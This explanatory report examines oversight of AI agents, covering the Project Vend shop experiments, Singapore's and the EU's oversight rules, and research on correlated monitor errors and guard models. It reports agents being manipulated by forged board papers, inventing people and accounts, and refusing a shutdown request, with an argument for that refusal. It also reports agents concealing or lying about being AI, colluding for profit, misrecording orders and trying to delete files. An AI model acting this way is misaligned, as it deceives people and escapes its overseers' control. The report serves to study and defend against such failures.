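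Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person. This resembles the human approval that Google recommends for large payments, except that the experimenters apparently placed Claudius's orders without judging whether each order made business sense. They wanted to see how the agent would do by itself.

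### Discounts and false beliefs in the first phase

Customers talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

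These failures were user-driven, although the users did little more than ask. Other losses began with ordinary requests. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The customers had not deceived Claudius, so this loss is better classed as a technical failure.

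Claudius also made mistakes that nobody had encouraged. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal only after recording an imaginary meeting at which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke. The employees' corrections did not really work, because Claudius replaced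 one false belief with another that happened to be harmless. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

The shop lost money overall, though Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training seems to have prepared it to refuse plainly dangerous requests, but not ones that were merely bad for business.

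### New tools and required procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up with the same main title, reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect a customer's money before placing an order.

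Anthropic considers required procedures one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. The prices and delivery times it quoted increased but became more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The procedures were instructions to Claudius, and Anthropic describes no software that would have blocked a quote if Claudius skipped the research. Written instructions failed to protect the databases at Replit and PocketOS, but they helped here, probably because most of the bad quotes came from carelessness. Once told to look up prices, Claudius had no reason to avoid doing so, and it no longer had to guess them. A customer determined to get a free cube could presumably still talk it out of using the result.

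### The AI chief executive's record

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius as chief executive. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a separate Slack channel. In one message, Seymour Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and ruled out any price with a margin below 50%.

After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of those it decided. Some of these customers may have deserved their money back. Anthropic does not report how many of the approvals were mistakes, so the supervisor's miss rate is unknown.

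The fall in discounts is less impressive because other concessions replaced them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of an item. If the shop had been giving away $600 a month, as 100 discounts of $4 and 10 refunds of $20, then cutting discounts by 80% and tripling refunds would raise the total to $680 ($80 in discounts and $600 in refunds). Anthropic does not publish the real amounts, but it says the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

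Some of the improvement probably had other causes. Anthropic says that better instructions to Claudius helped curb its unwise discounts, and that employees were getting tired of asking for them. Anthropic also kept changing the set-up and had no comparison shop without a supervisor, so it could not measure whether the procedures helped more than the supervisor did. Its judgement that they did seems reasonable, given how often the supervisor gave in.

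### Why the supervisor shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful made it treat customers as a friend would. A second copy asked to approve a refund has the same inclination and the same gaps in knowledge. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in bulk in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, forbids such contracts.

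The two agents also influenced each other directly. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the agents had been chatting all night, exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this. But a supervisor that holds long conversations with the agent it supervises is easily drawn into the same mistake. Seymour Cash heard about customers' requests largely from Claudius, which the customer might already have persuaded. Auto mode's classifier avoids part of this problem because Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads.

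A different division of labour worked better. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks.

### The forged board papers

In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try both versions of the shop in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who stocked the shelves, describes the three-week test in an article carried by To Vima. The first version refused improper requests while only a few colleagues were using it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

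One of them, Katherine Long, sent Claudius more than 140 messages and persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, which the shop gave away, although the journalists later returned the PlayStation. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

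After a week, the journalists switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it turned down price cuts and unusual orders. Long then produced a forged document and notes from an imaginary board meeting as evidence that the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

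The procedures didn't help here because an accurate cost estimate is useless to an agent that believes it must not charge. The supervisor didn't help either, because its authority depended on its own judgement of whether a document was real. Ordinary checkout software could have prevented both giveaways, whatever Claudius or Seymour Cash believed about the board, by rejecting any price below cost unless a named employee approved it from their own account. Such a rule would also block some sensible decisions, such as selling off food that is about to expire, unless somebody wrote an exception.

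Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation history filled its context window. If so, customers who kept talking to it had a better chance of persuading it. A supervisor that judged each request using only the shop's rules and the order might resist this pressure better, but neither company reports testing one.

### When people had to step in

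People caught several of the agents' mistakes during the second phase. An employee who knew about the Onion Futures Act told the agents that their onion contract was illegal, and Seymour Cash cancelled it. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then offered the person who had reported the thefts a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone.

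In both cases, a colleague happened to see the exchange and intervened. Few businesses can count on that. When a customer negotiates with a shop's agent in a private chat, no knowledgeable bystander sees the conversation, and the customer may not want to correct a mistake that benefits him.

The project's overseers intervened in a third case. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", then asked to change this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The overseers had to restore Seymour Cash to the post, which they could do without persuading Claudius because they controlled the software.

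### Andon Labs' experiments in 2026

In mid-2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference and invited about 25 of the magazine's journalists to test it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. These results may reflect progress since the newsroom test, but Claudius had also refused sensitive items in 2025, and one forged letter is a much easier test than a campaign of 140 messages.

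Vendo made its worst mistakes when dozens of requests arrived at once, and they did not involve deception. It lost track of some orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. A person reading its notes would have thought all was well, so the useful check would have been to compare them with suppliers' order confirmations.

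A staff member also asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. An agent probably shouldn't obey such a request from anyone in the chat, because then any customer could close the shop. The people responsible for the agent therefore need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its agreement.

Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco in April, run by an agent called Luna with $100,000 to spend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report that $60,000 remained. At that monthly rate, the store would lose $31,500 to $41,500 in five months, so ordinary costs and weak sales could explain the $40,000 decline without any customer manipulating the agent.

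Luna also caused problems unprompted. It did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, reasoning that this would put good candidates off. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it forgot to schedule staff for the opening day and had to call in an employee at the last minute. At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff warned that they would explode. The same agent pretended to be a human employee when it applied for an alcohol licence.

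Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that these businesses run without human decision-makers and that people could hardly do better than the vending agent at Anthropic. He gave no figures for the second claim, and his company has an interest in making it. Andon Labs has begun offering its platform to others and, on its Y Combinator profile, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Its own shop relies on people more than he suggests. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employs the staff, and according to the September report, people still have to approve Luna's decisions.

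A later model was nearly the opposite of the lenient Claudius. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 in a simulated vending business. The model "lied and colluded" its way to a record profit, according to a TechCrunch summary quoted in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026). A supervisor that watches only for excessive discounts would miss this behaviour and might even reward it.

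### What one office shop can show

Project Vend is good evidence that customers can talk an agent out of its instructions. It also shows that adding a supervisor based on the same model doesn't reliably prevent this, since one successful forgery is enough to establish that. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary business, because Anthropic's employees and the journalists had time to try to fool Claudius and enjoyed doing it, while most customers of an airline or a bank just want their problem solved.

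The agents also had weaker safeguards than a careful company would use. The head of Anthropic's testing team said that the model in the newsroom had fewer guardrails than the versions offered to customers, and Anthropic had deliberately added no classifiers against manipulation. But similar behaviour also occurs in models other than Claude. *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* describes "extreme sycophancy" and deception in Andon Labs' vending machines up to August 2025, and gives the example of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, lying about fire-safety documents.

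In other ways the test was too easy. Anthropic's employees were dealing with their own company and stood to gain little more than a cheap tungsten cube, and they eventually lost interest. Fraudsters who could make real money would be more persistent, and could share any trick that worked. Some might spend a long time looking for a weakness, because one success can be very valuable. In the newsroom, for example, the agent made everything free for all customers after one of them showed it forged documents.

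## What Singapore and the European Union require of human oversight

Project Vend's mistakes mostly cost the shop money. When a bank uses an agent to handle loan applications, a mistake can also deny a loan to someone who could have repaid it. Singapore and the European Union have both set out how people should oversee such an agent. Singapore does so in two voluntary frameworks specifically for agents, and the EU does so in its AI Act, which is binding but has no separate rules for agents.

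Suppose the bank's agent handles personal loans. It reads the applicant's payslips, requests a credit report and calculates how much she can repay. It can then propose a decision, write to her and start the payment.

### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents. IMDA launched it on January 22, 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The government's launch notice from MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents the framework as guidance. Companies need not follow it, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to what their agents do.

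The first step is to decide, before deployment, what the agent should be able to do. A mistake does more harm if the agent handles sensitive data or takes actions that are hard to reverse, and is more likely if the task is complex or the agent reads content from outside. All four conditions apply to the loan agent, so the bank should restrict it tightly. IMDA advises enforcing restrictions in software where possible instead of relying on instructions in the agent's prompt. If the agent has no reason to change credit records, for example, the bank should not give it a tool for changing them.

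Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does this with an agent that runs its payroll. Each month, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total payout. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent never sees the personal data, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent leak it. A bank would find this harder to copy, because the loan agent has to read payslips.

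IMDA also advises against giving an agent permissions that its user lacks. Following this advice would not have prevented the outage at Amazon, where the Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. IMDA's separate advice to grant only the access a task needs is more useful in such cases.

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests letting users add their own checkpoints. At the bank, a person might have to approve every refusal and payment, and any attempt to open records unrelated to the application. A loan officer could also ask to see every loan above $20,000. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests denying it by default. The bank would have to make sure that this leaves the application waiting rather than refusing it automatically.

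Dayos, a company that sells automation software, used a similar method for its own IT requests. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

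Dayos counts password resets and access requests among the fully reversible 60%. This seems too optimistic. If the agent gives an impostor access, Dayos can revoke it later but cannot take back anything the impostor has already copied.

Singapore's OCBC group is more cautious. Its AI agents draft memos on the source of a private banking client's wealth, and designated staff make the final decision. A bank that followed this example would let the loan agent prepare an assessment but not approve or refuse applicants.

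### A checkpoint before each financial action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed a second framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with banks and technology companies. MAS published it on July 3, 2026. SAFR covers actions such as approving credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes how SAFR works. When an agent proposes an action, software checks the agent's identity against a register and retrieves the relevant rules from the bank's own repository. A "disposition engine" then denies the action, sends it to a person, carries it out, or carries it out and flags it for monitoring. An audit log records the decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

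The bank sets the rules, and might deny any payment to an account that is not in the applicant's name, send refusals to a loan officer, and let the agent request a missing payslip by itself. Letting an action go ahead and monitoring it would suit an unusual letter better than an unusual payment, since the money may be gone before anyone checks.

Each proposed action comes with the agent's reasons and supporting evidence. These help anyone who investigates the action later, but they can mislead a person or model judging it, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

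Banks can have the agent produce this record or use a gateway that intercepts its calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer because it can record calls that the agent fails to log, provided that every route to the bank's systems passes through it. Treblle, a software vendor, argues that a proper audit trail must capture the full content of every call. For a loan agent, that would create another large store of applicants' financial data for the bank to protect.

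Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS also has general guidelines on AI risk, which urge banks to match their controls to the risk, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB.

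### Override rates and response times

In its May revision, IMDA added ways to test whether human reviewers are still paying attention. An organisation can track how quickly reviewers respond and what share of the agent's actions they reject or change (the override rate). A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and fast responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

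These figures are easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose the loan agent makes 500 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 10 has an override rate of 2%, but so does a reviewer who overrides 10 at random and catches, on average, 0.2 of the wrong ones. The rate is also noisy when a reviewer sees few cases. With 50 recommendations a month and the same error rate, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override in more than a third of months.

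Response times are better evidence of neglect than of care. Someone who approves a 30-page application in four seconds has not read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Looking for outliers has a similar weakness, because it would also flag the one careful reviewer in a careless team. If managers set targets for these figures, reviewers can meet them by waiting before they click or by overriding a few more cases.

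A bank would learn more by having a second person re-examine a sample of decisions, or by planting known errors as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Override rates and response times can still help it decide whose work to check first.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets extensive requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so the loan agent is high-risk. An agent that assessed only companies would not be high-risk on this ground.

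Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
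- intervene or stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own loan agent has the duties of both provider and deployer.

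Article 14 does not specify how many decisions people must review or how quickly they must be able to step in. Its only explicit requirement on automation bias is that the design help overseers stay aware of it. A loan officer can know about automation bias and still approve everything. IMDA's advice to measure reviewers' behaviour is therefore more demanding on this point, but it is voluntary.

These duties would have applied to the loan agent from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under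 the duties only if its design later changes significantly. That could happen quickly to an agent whose developers keep adding tools.

### Why the article is hard to apply to agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) analysed these duties before the postponement. It points out that an agent takes intermediate steps without approval for each one, which leaves a gap in oversight. A loan officer who sees only the final recommendation may not know that the agent misread a payslip several steps earlier.

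Overriding and stopping an agent are also harder, because its output includes actions. The officer can withdraw a refusal letter but may be unable to recover money the agent has paid out. If she stops the agent after the applicant has signed a contract but before the payment, someone still has to complete the loan, so a safe stop requires a procedure for unfinished work as well as a stop button.

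Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may lead agents to evade oversight. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to get around whatever prevents completion, much as OpenAI's model got past a scanner in July. The bank must therefore keep the monitoring and the stop mechanism out of the agent's reach. Nannini and colleagues want access limits to sit outside the language model too, which is consistent with IMDA's preference for software limits.

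An agent's behaviour can also drift after launch, for instance as it accumulates memories. The Act distinguishes changes the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment of the system. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Providers had little official help with these problems. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. For the loan agent, that could include a husband whose salary appears in the applicant's bank statements.

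### The loan agent under both approaches

| Layer | Singapore's voluntary frameworks | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Restrict tools and data, check each action against the bank's rules, and keep a tamper-evident log | Record events automatically, protect the system against attack, and provide a safe way to stop it |
| AI-based | Consider using other agents to monitor the loan agent and flag unusual behaviour | No general duty to add a second model |
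| Human | Approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and audit the reviewers | Assign trained people who can understand, monitor, override and stop the agent |

Neither approach requires AI-based oversight, although it suits some problems in lending. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. A loan agent could make the same mistake with a medical bill in a bank statement. A second model could help catch such details, because it would be hard to write a fixed rule that recognises all of them and a busy loan officer may miss them.

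### Whether an AI reviewer could handle almost every approval

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month. An AI reviewer clears 9,900 of the agent's proposed decisions and sends the other 100 to loan officers.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they approve every decision. The article's last paragraph supports this reading. For certain biometric identification systems, it normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required something similar for credit but did not. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and experiments suggest that people who approve long series of requests do this badly. Officers with 100 difficult cases could examine each one properly, and the bank would avoid much of the cost of human review.

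However, an officer can override a decision only if she knows about it. Article 14 refers to overriding the system "in any particular situation", but that power does little for the 9,900 applicants whose files she never opens. She may also come to trust the AI reviewer's selection as uncritically as others trust the agent. If the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's, both might undervalue irregular income, and none of the resulting refusals would reach a person. Officers who see only flagged cases would also learn little about how the system handles ordinary ones, making its limits harder to understand.

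Such a system could probably satisfy Article 14 if officers also checked some of the decisions that the AI reviewer had cleared. If 1% of the cleared decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about three errors, with only a 5% chance of containing none. The officers would have to recognise the errors and have the power to open any file, reverse any decision and stop the agent. Without such a sample, the bank would know little about how often the reviewer missed errors and would struggle to show that its oversight was effective. This is an interpretation, and regulators or courts could read the article more strictly.

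The bank would also have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it lists the refusal of an online credit application as an example. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then ask for a person to intervene. A refusal checked only by an AI reviewer is still automated, so the bank has a good reason to send refusals to loan officers and let the AI reviewer handle mainly approvals.

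### What developers report doing

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. The developers already used many of the controls that IMDA recommends, including human oversight, access controls and limits on actions. However, they typically relied on prompts to define what an agent must not do. Eight named violations of these rules as a risk, and one said the constraints were "not really constraints". A cybersecurity team had flagged another developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other files and folders in a file system.

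Nineteen described problems with accuracy, which grow as errors build up over several steps. One developer set a minimum performance of 80% for this reason. Even that can be low for a long task, because an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes only about a third of five-step tasks without a mistake, if errors are independent.

Eight said it was hard to reproduce what an agent did. One had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the product more adaptable but less repeatable. A bank's agent might give two similar applicants different answers. Full logs would help the bank trace each decision, as the EU rules require, but would not make the agent consistent.

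Lee and colleagues found that developers also lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. IMDA recommends testing before launch whether an agent asks for approval when it should, but these interviews suggest this testing is still immature. Many controls also reduced the autonomy that made the agents useful. That loss of autonomy may be acceptable in lending, where a system that only drafts assessments, like OCBC's, can still save staff a lot of work.

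All the developers worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board, and all had already worked on the risks of agents. Practice elsewhere may well be weaker. The developers prioritized risks that threatened performance, adoption or clients' needs over wider harms such as lost privacy. A bank's developers could easily overlook an applicant wrongly refused a loan for the same reason, since she may borrow elsewhere and never appear in the product's figures. But the developers also addressed risks to comply with regulations, so a binding duty may get attention that voluntary guidance does not.

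## How much protection each added layer gives

An added layer increases protection only by catching dangerous actions that the other layers miss. These catches can rarely be counted, but they can be in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, because the testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910. If either could have blocked a command, 110 would still have gone through. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have prevented only 6 misses, while adding the classifier to the testers would have prevented 800.

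The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of the 116 that got past the classifier, a difference too large to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

### Calculating a combined miss rate

Suppose two checks judge the same dangerous actions, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and either can block. A dangerous action then gets through only if both checks miss it. The probability of this depends on the correlation r between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one check gives no information about the other. If r is 1, the two checks miss exactly the same actions. The formula is:

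P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

It follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two misses is the rate at which they occur together minus m₁m₂, and r is that covariance divided by the product of the misses' standard deviations. A miss either happens or doesn't, so its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).

Two independent checks that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss 2.9%. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, they would together miss 9.9%. The second check would still catch 83% of all dangerous actions, but only about two in five of those the first one missed.

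For the testers and the classifier, an r of about 0.09 is not negligible, because the highest possible value here is about 0.14, which would mean that the testers caught none of the classifier's misses. Two checks with very different miss rates can't be strongly correlated, and in this case most of the testers' 910 misses had to be on commands that the classifier caught. The share of one check's misses that the other catches is easier to interpret than r, and an operator can measure it by running both checks on the same dangerous cases.

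Misses can be correlated even if the two checks have nothing in common, because some dangerous actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of dangerous actions are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, or 17% overall. Even if the checks are independent within each half, both will miss 5.1% of dangerous actions, nearly twice the 2.9% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

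A crude check can be almost as useful as a good one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a fixed spending limit stops 30% of dangerous actions, including 30% of those the classifier misses. Adding it cuts the share of dangerous actions missed from 17% to 11.9%, compared with 9.9% for adding another classifier whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. In practice the benefit may be smaller, because people write fixed rules for familiar dangers, which classifiers probably also recognise.

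### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

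Using a model from another company helped a little. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on questions both got wrong, after adjusting for accuracy. On the larger one, sharing a company added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. An operator who pairs the best models from two rival companies may therefore get less variety than expected. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

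These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, so they can't serve as values of r. Two monitors that both approve a dangerous action can only be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring r with a test in which twenty models used résumés to rate how well applicants fitted particular jobs, and each rating was compared with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the shared error, because an odd rating by the person makes both models look wrong in the same direction. None of these tasks involved monitoring an agent, so 0.5 is only a plausible value for illustration.

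Shared errors also distort measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, an operator who has a language model grade a monitor's decisions may undercount the monitor's misses.

### Models that judge their own actions

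A model reviewing its own work has a further problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. In some tests, the conversation showed the action as something the model had just done, and in others a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

Models were often more lenient towards an action that appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 straight after disclosing it. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

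The bias also made ratings less informative. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen correct patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one. When GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the chance fell to 89%, mainly because the model scored incorrect patches too highly. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written something had very little effect on the bias. The bias came mostly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had produced the action. An operator can therefore avoid much of the bias by asking for the review in a new conversation, even with the same model. Claude Code and Codex both use a separate reviewer, so the bias should affect them less than an agent asked to check itself.

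Khullar and colleagues also found little or no bias when the action came from another model or a person, which is a reason to use a different model as the reviewer. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples written by others, and a self-reviewing agent looks more reliable on these than it will be on its own actions.

Running the same model in a new conversation does not give it new knowledge, so a second agent can make the same mistake as the first. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive was a separate agent from the shopkeeper but accepted the same forged board papers. A model from another family might not have accepted them.

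### Guard models on whole runs

Guard models are AI models trained to detect unsafe content or behaviour. *AgentDoG* compares several of them with general-purpose models on three sets of recorded agent runs. One set, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs that average about nine turns each. The table gives miss rates for all three sets and false-alarm rates for ATBench, calculated from the published results.

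| Model | R-Judge misses | ASSE-Safety misses | ATBench misses | ATBench false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDoG, 4-billion-parameter version | 2.0% | 22.7% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 27.5% | 19.2% | 6.4% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.3% | 9.5% | 41.6% | 6.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 43.6% | 72.2% | 83.6% | 0.0% |

Each model's miss rate varies by test set, so an operator has no single figure to put into the formula. ShieldAgent missed the fewest unsafe runs on two of the sets but missed more than 40% on ATBench. The AgentDoG model did well on ATBench partly because the same method generated its training data and the test, although with different tools. Several of the general models also helped label ATBench, which may have improved their scores. The false-alarm rates are per run, so they can't be compared with auto mode's 0.4% per action.

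LlamaGuard comes from a line of models that judge chat messages, and it often missed unsafe steps mid-run. How an operator uses a guard also matters. The older LlamaGuard 3 missed 93% of unsafe runs on ATBench. But when Xiong and colleagues had it check every step and stop the run at the first sign of danger, successful prompt injections fell from 16.6% to 6.8%. This setup also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 68% to 59%.

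ATBench offers weak evidence that mixing model families helps. Four models from different companies or families judged each of the 500 runs, and they disagreed on 227. Much of that disagreement may come from one weak model, QwQ-32B, which was wrong on 185 runs when *AgentDoG* scored it separately.

### Differences by source of risk

*AgentDoG* reports detection results by test set, not by the source of the danger, but it does measure how well models identify the source of an unsafe run from eight options. Its own specialised model was right 82% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 42%, even though GPT-5.2 detected nearly all the unsafe runs. An operator could therefore rely on a general model to raise an alarm but should be cautious about its explanation. A wrong explanation could lead to the wrong fix, since a planted instruction calls for a different change from a user's excessive permissions.

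The tests by Xiong and colleagues come closer to a comparison by source, because each of their four test sets focuses on a different kind of problem. They ran the agent on Qwen3-32B and trained a guard model called Vanguard.

| Test set | Main problem tested | Success with no guard | With LlamaGuard 3 | With LlamaFirewall | With Vanguard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases | Instructions planted in data | 16.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
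| Agent-SafetyBench, 2,000 cases | Risky tool use and broken safety rules | 29.3% | 12.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB, 400 cases | Attacks spread over many turns, including poisoned memory | 28.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench, 570 cases | Unsafe planning | 84.2% | 38.1% | 53.0% | 7.5% |

"Success" here means that the attack worked or that the agent did something unsafe by the test's definition. The three guards performed similarly on data-related attacks but very differently on planning, which is mostly a technical risk. Vanguard's advantage on planning seems to come from predicting where a run is heading before judging it, though it was also trained on examples of planning failures.

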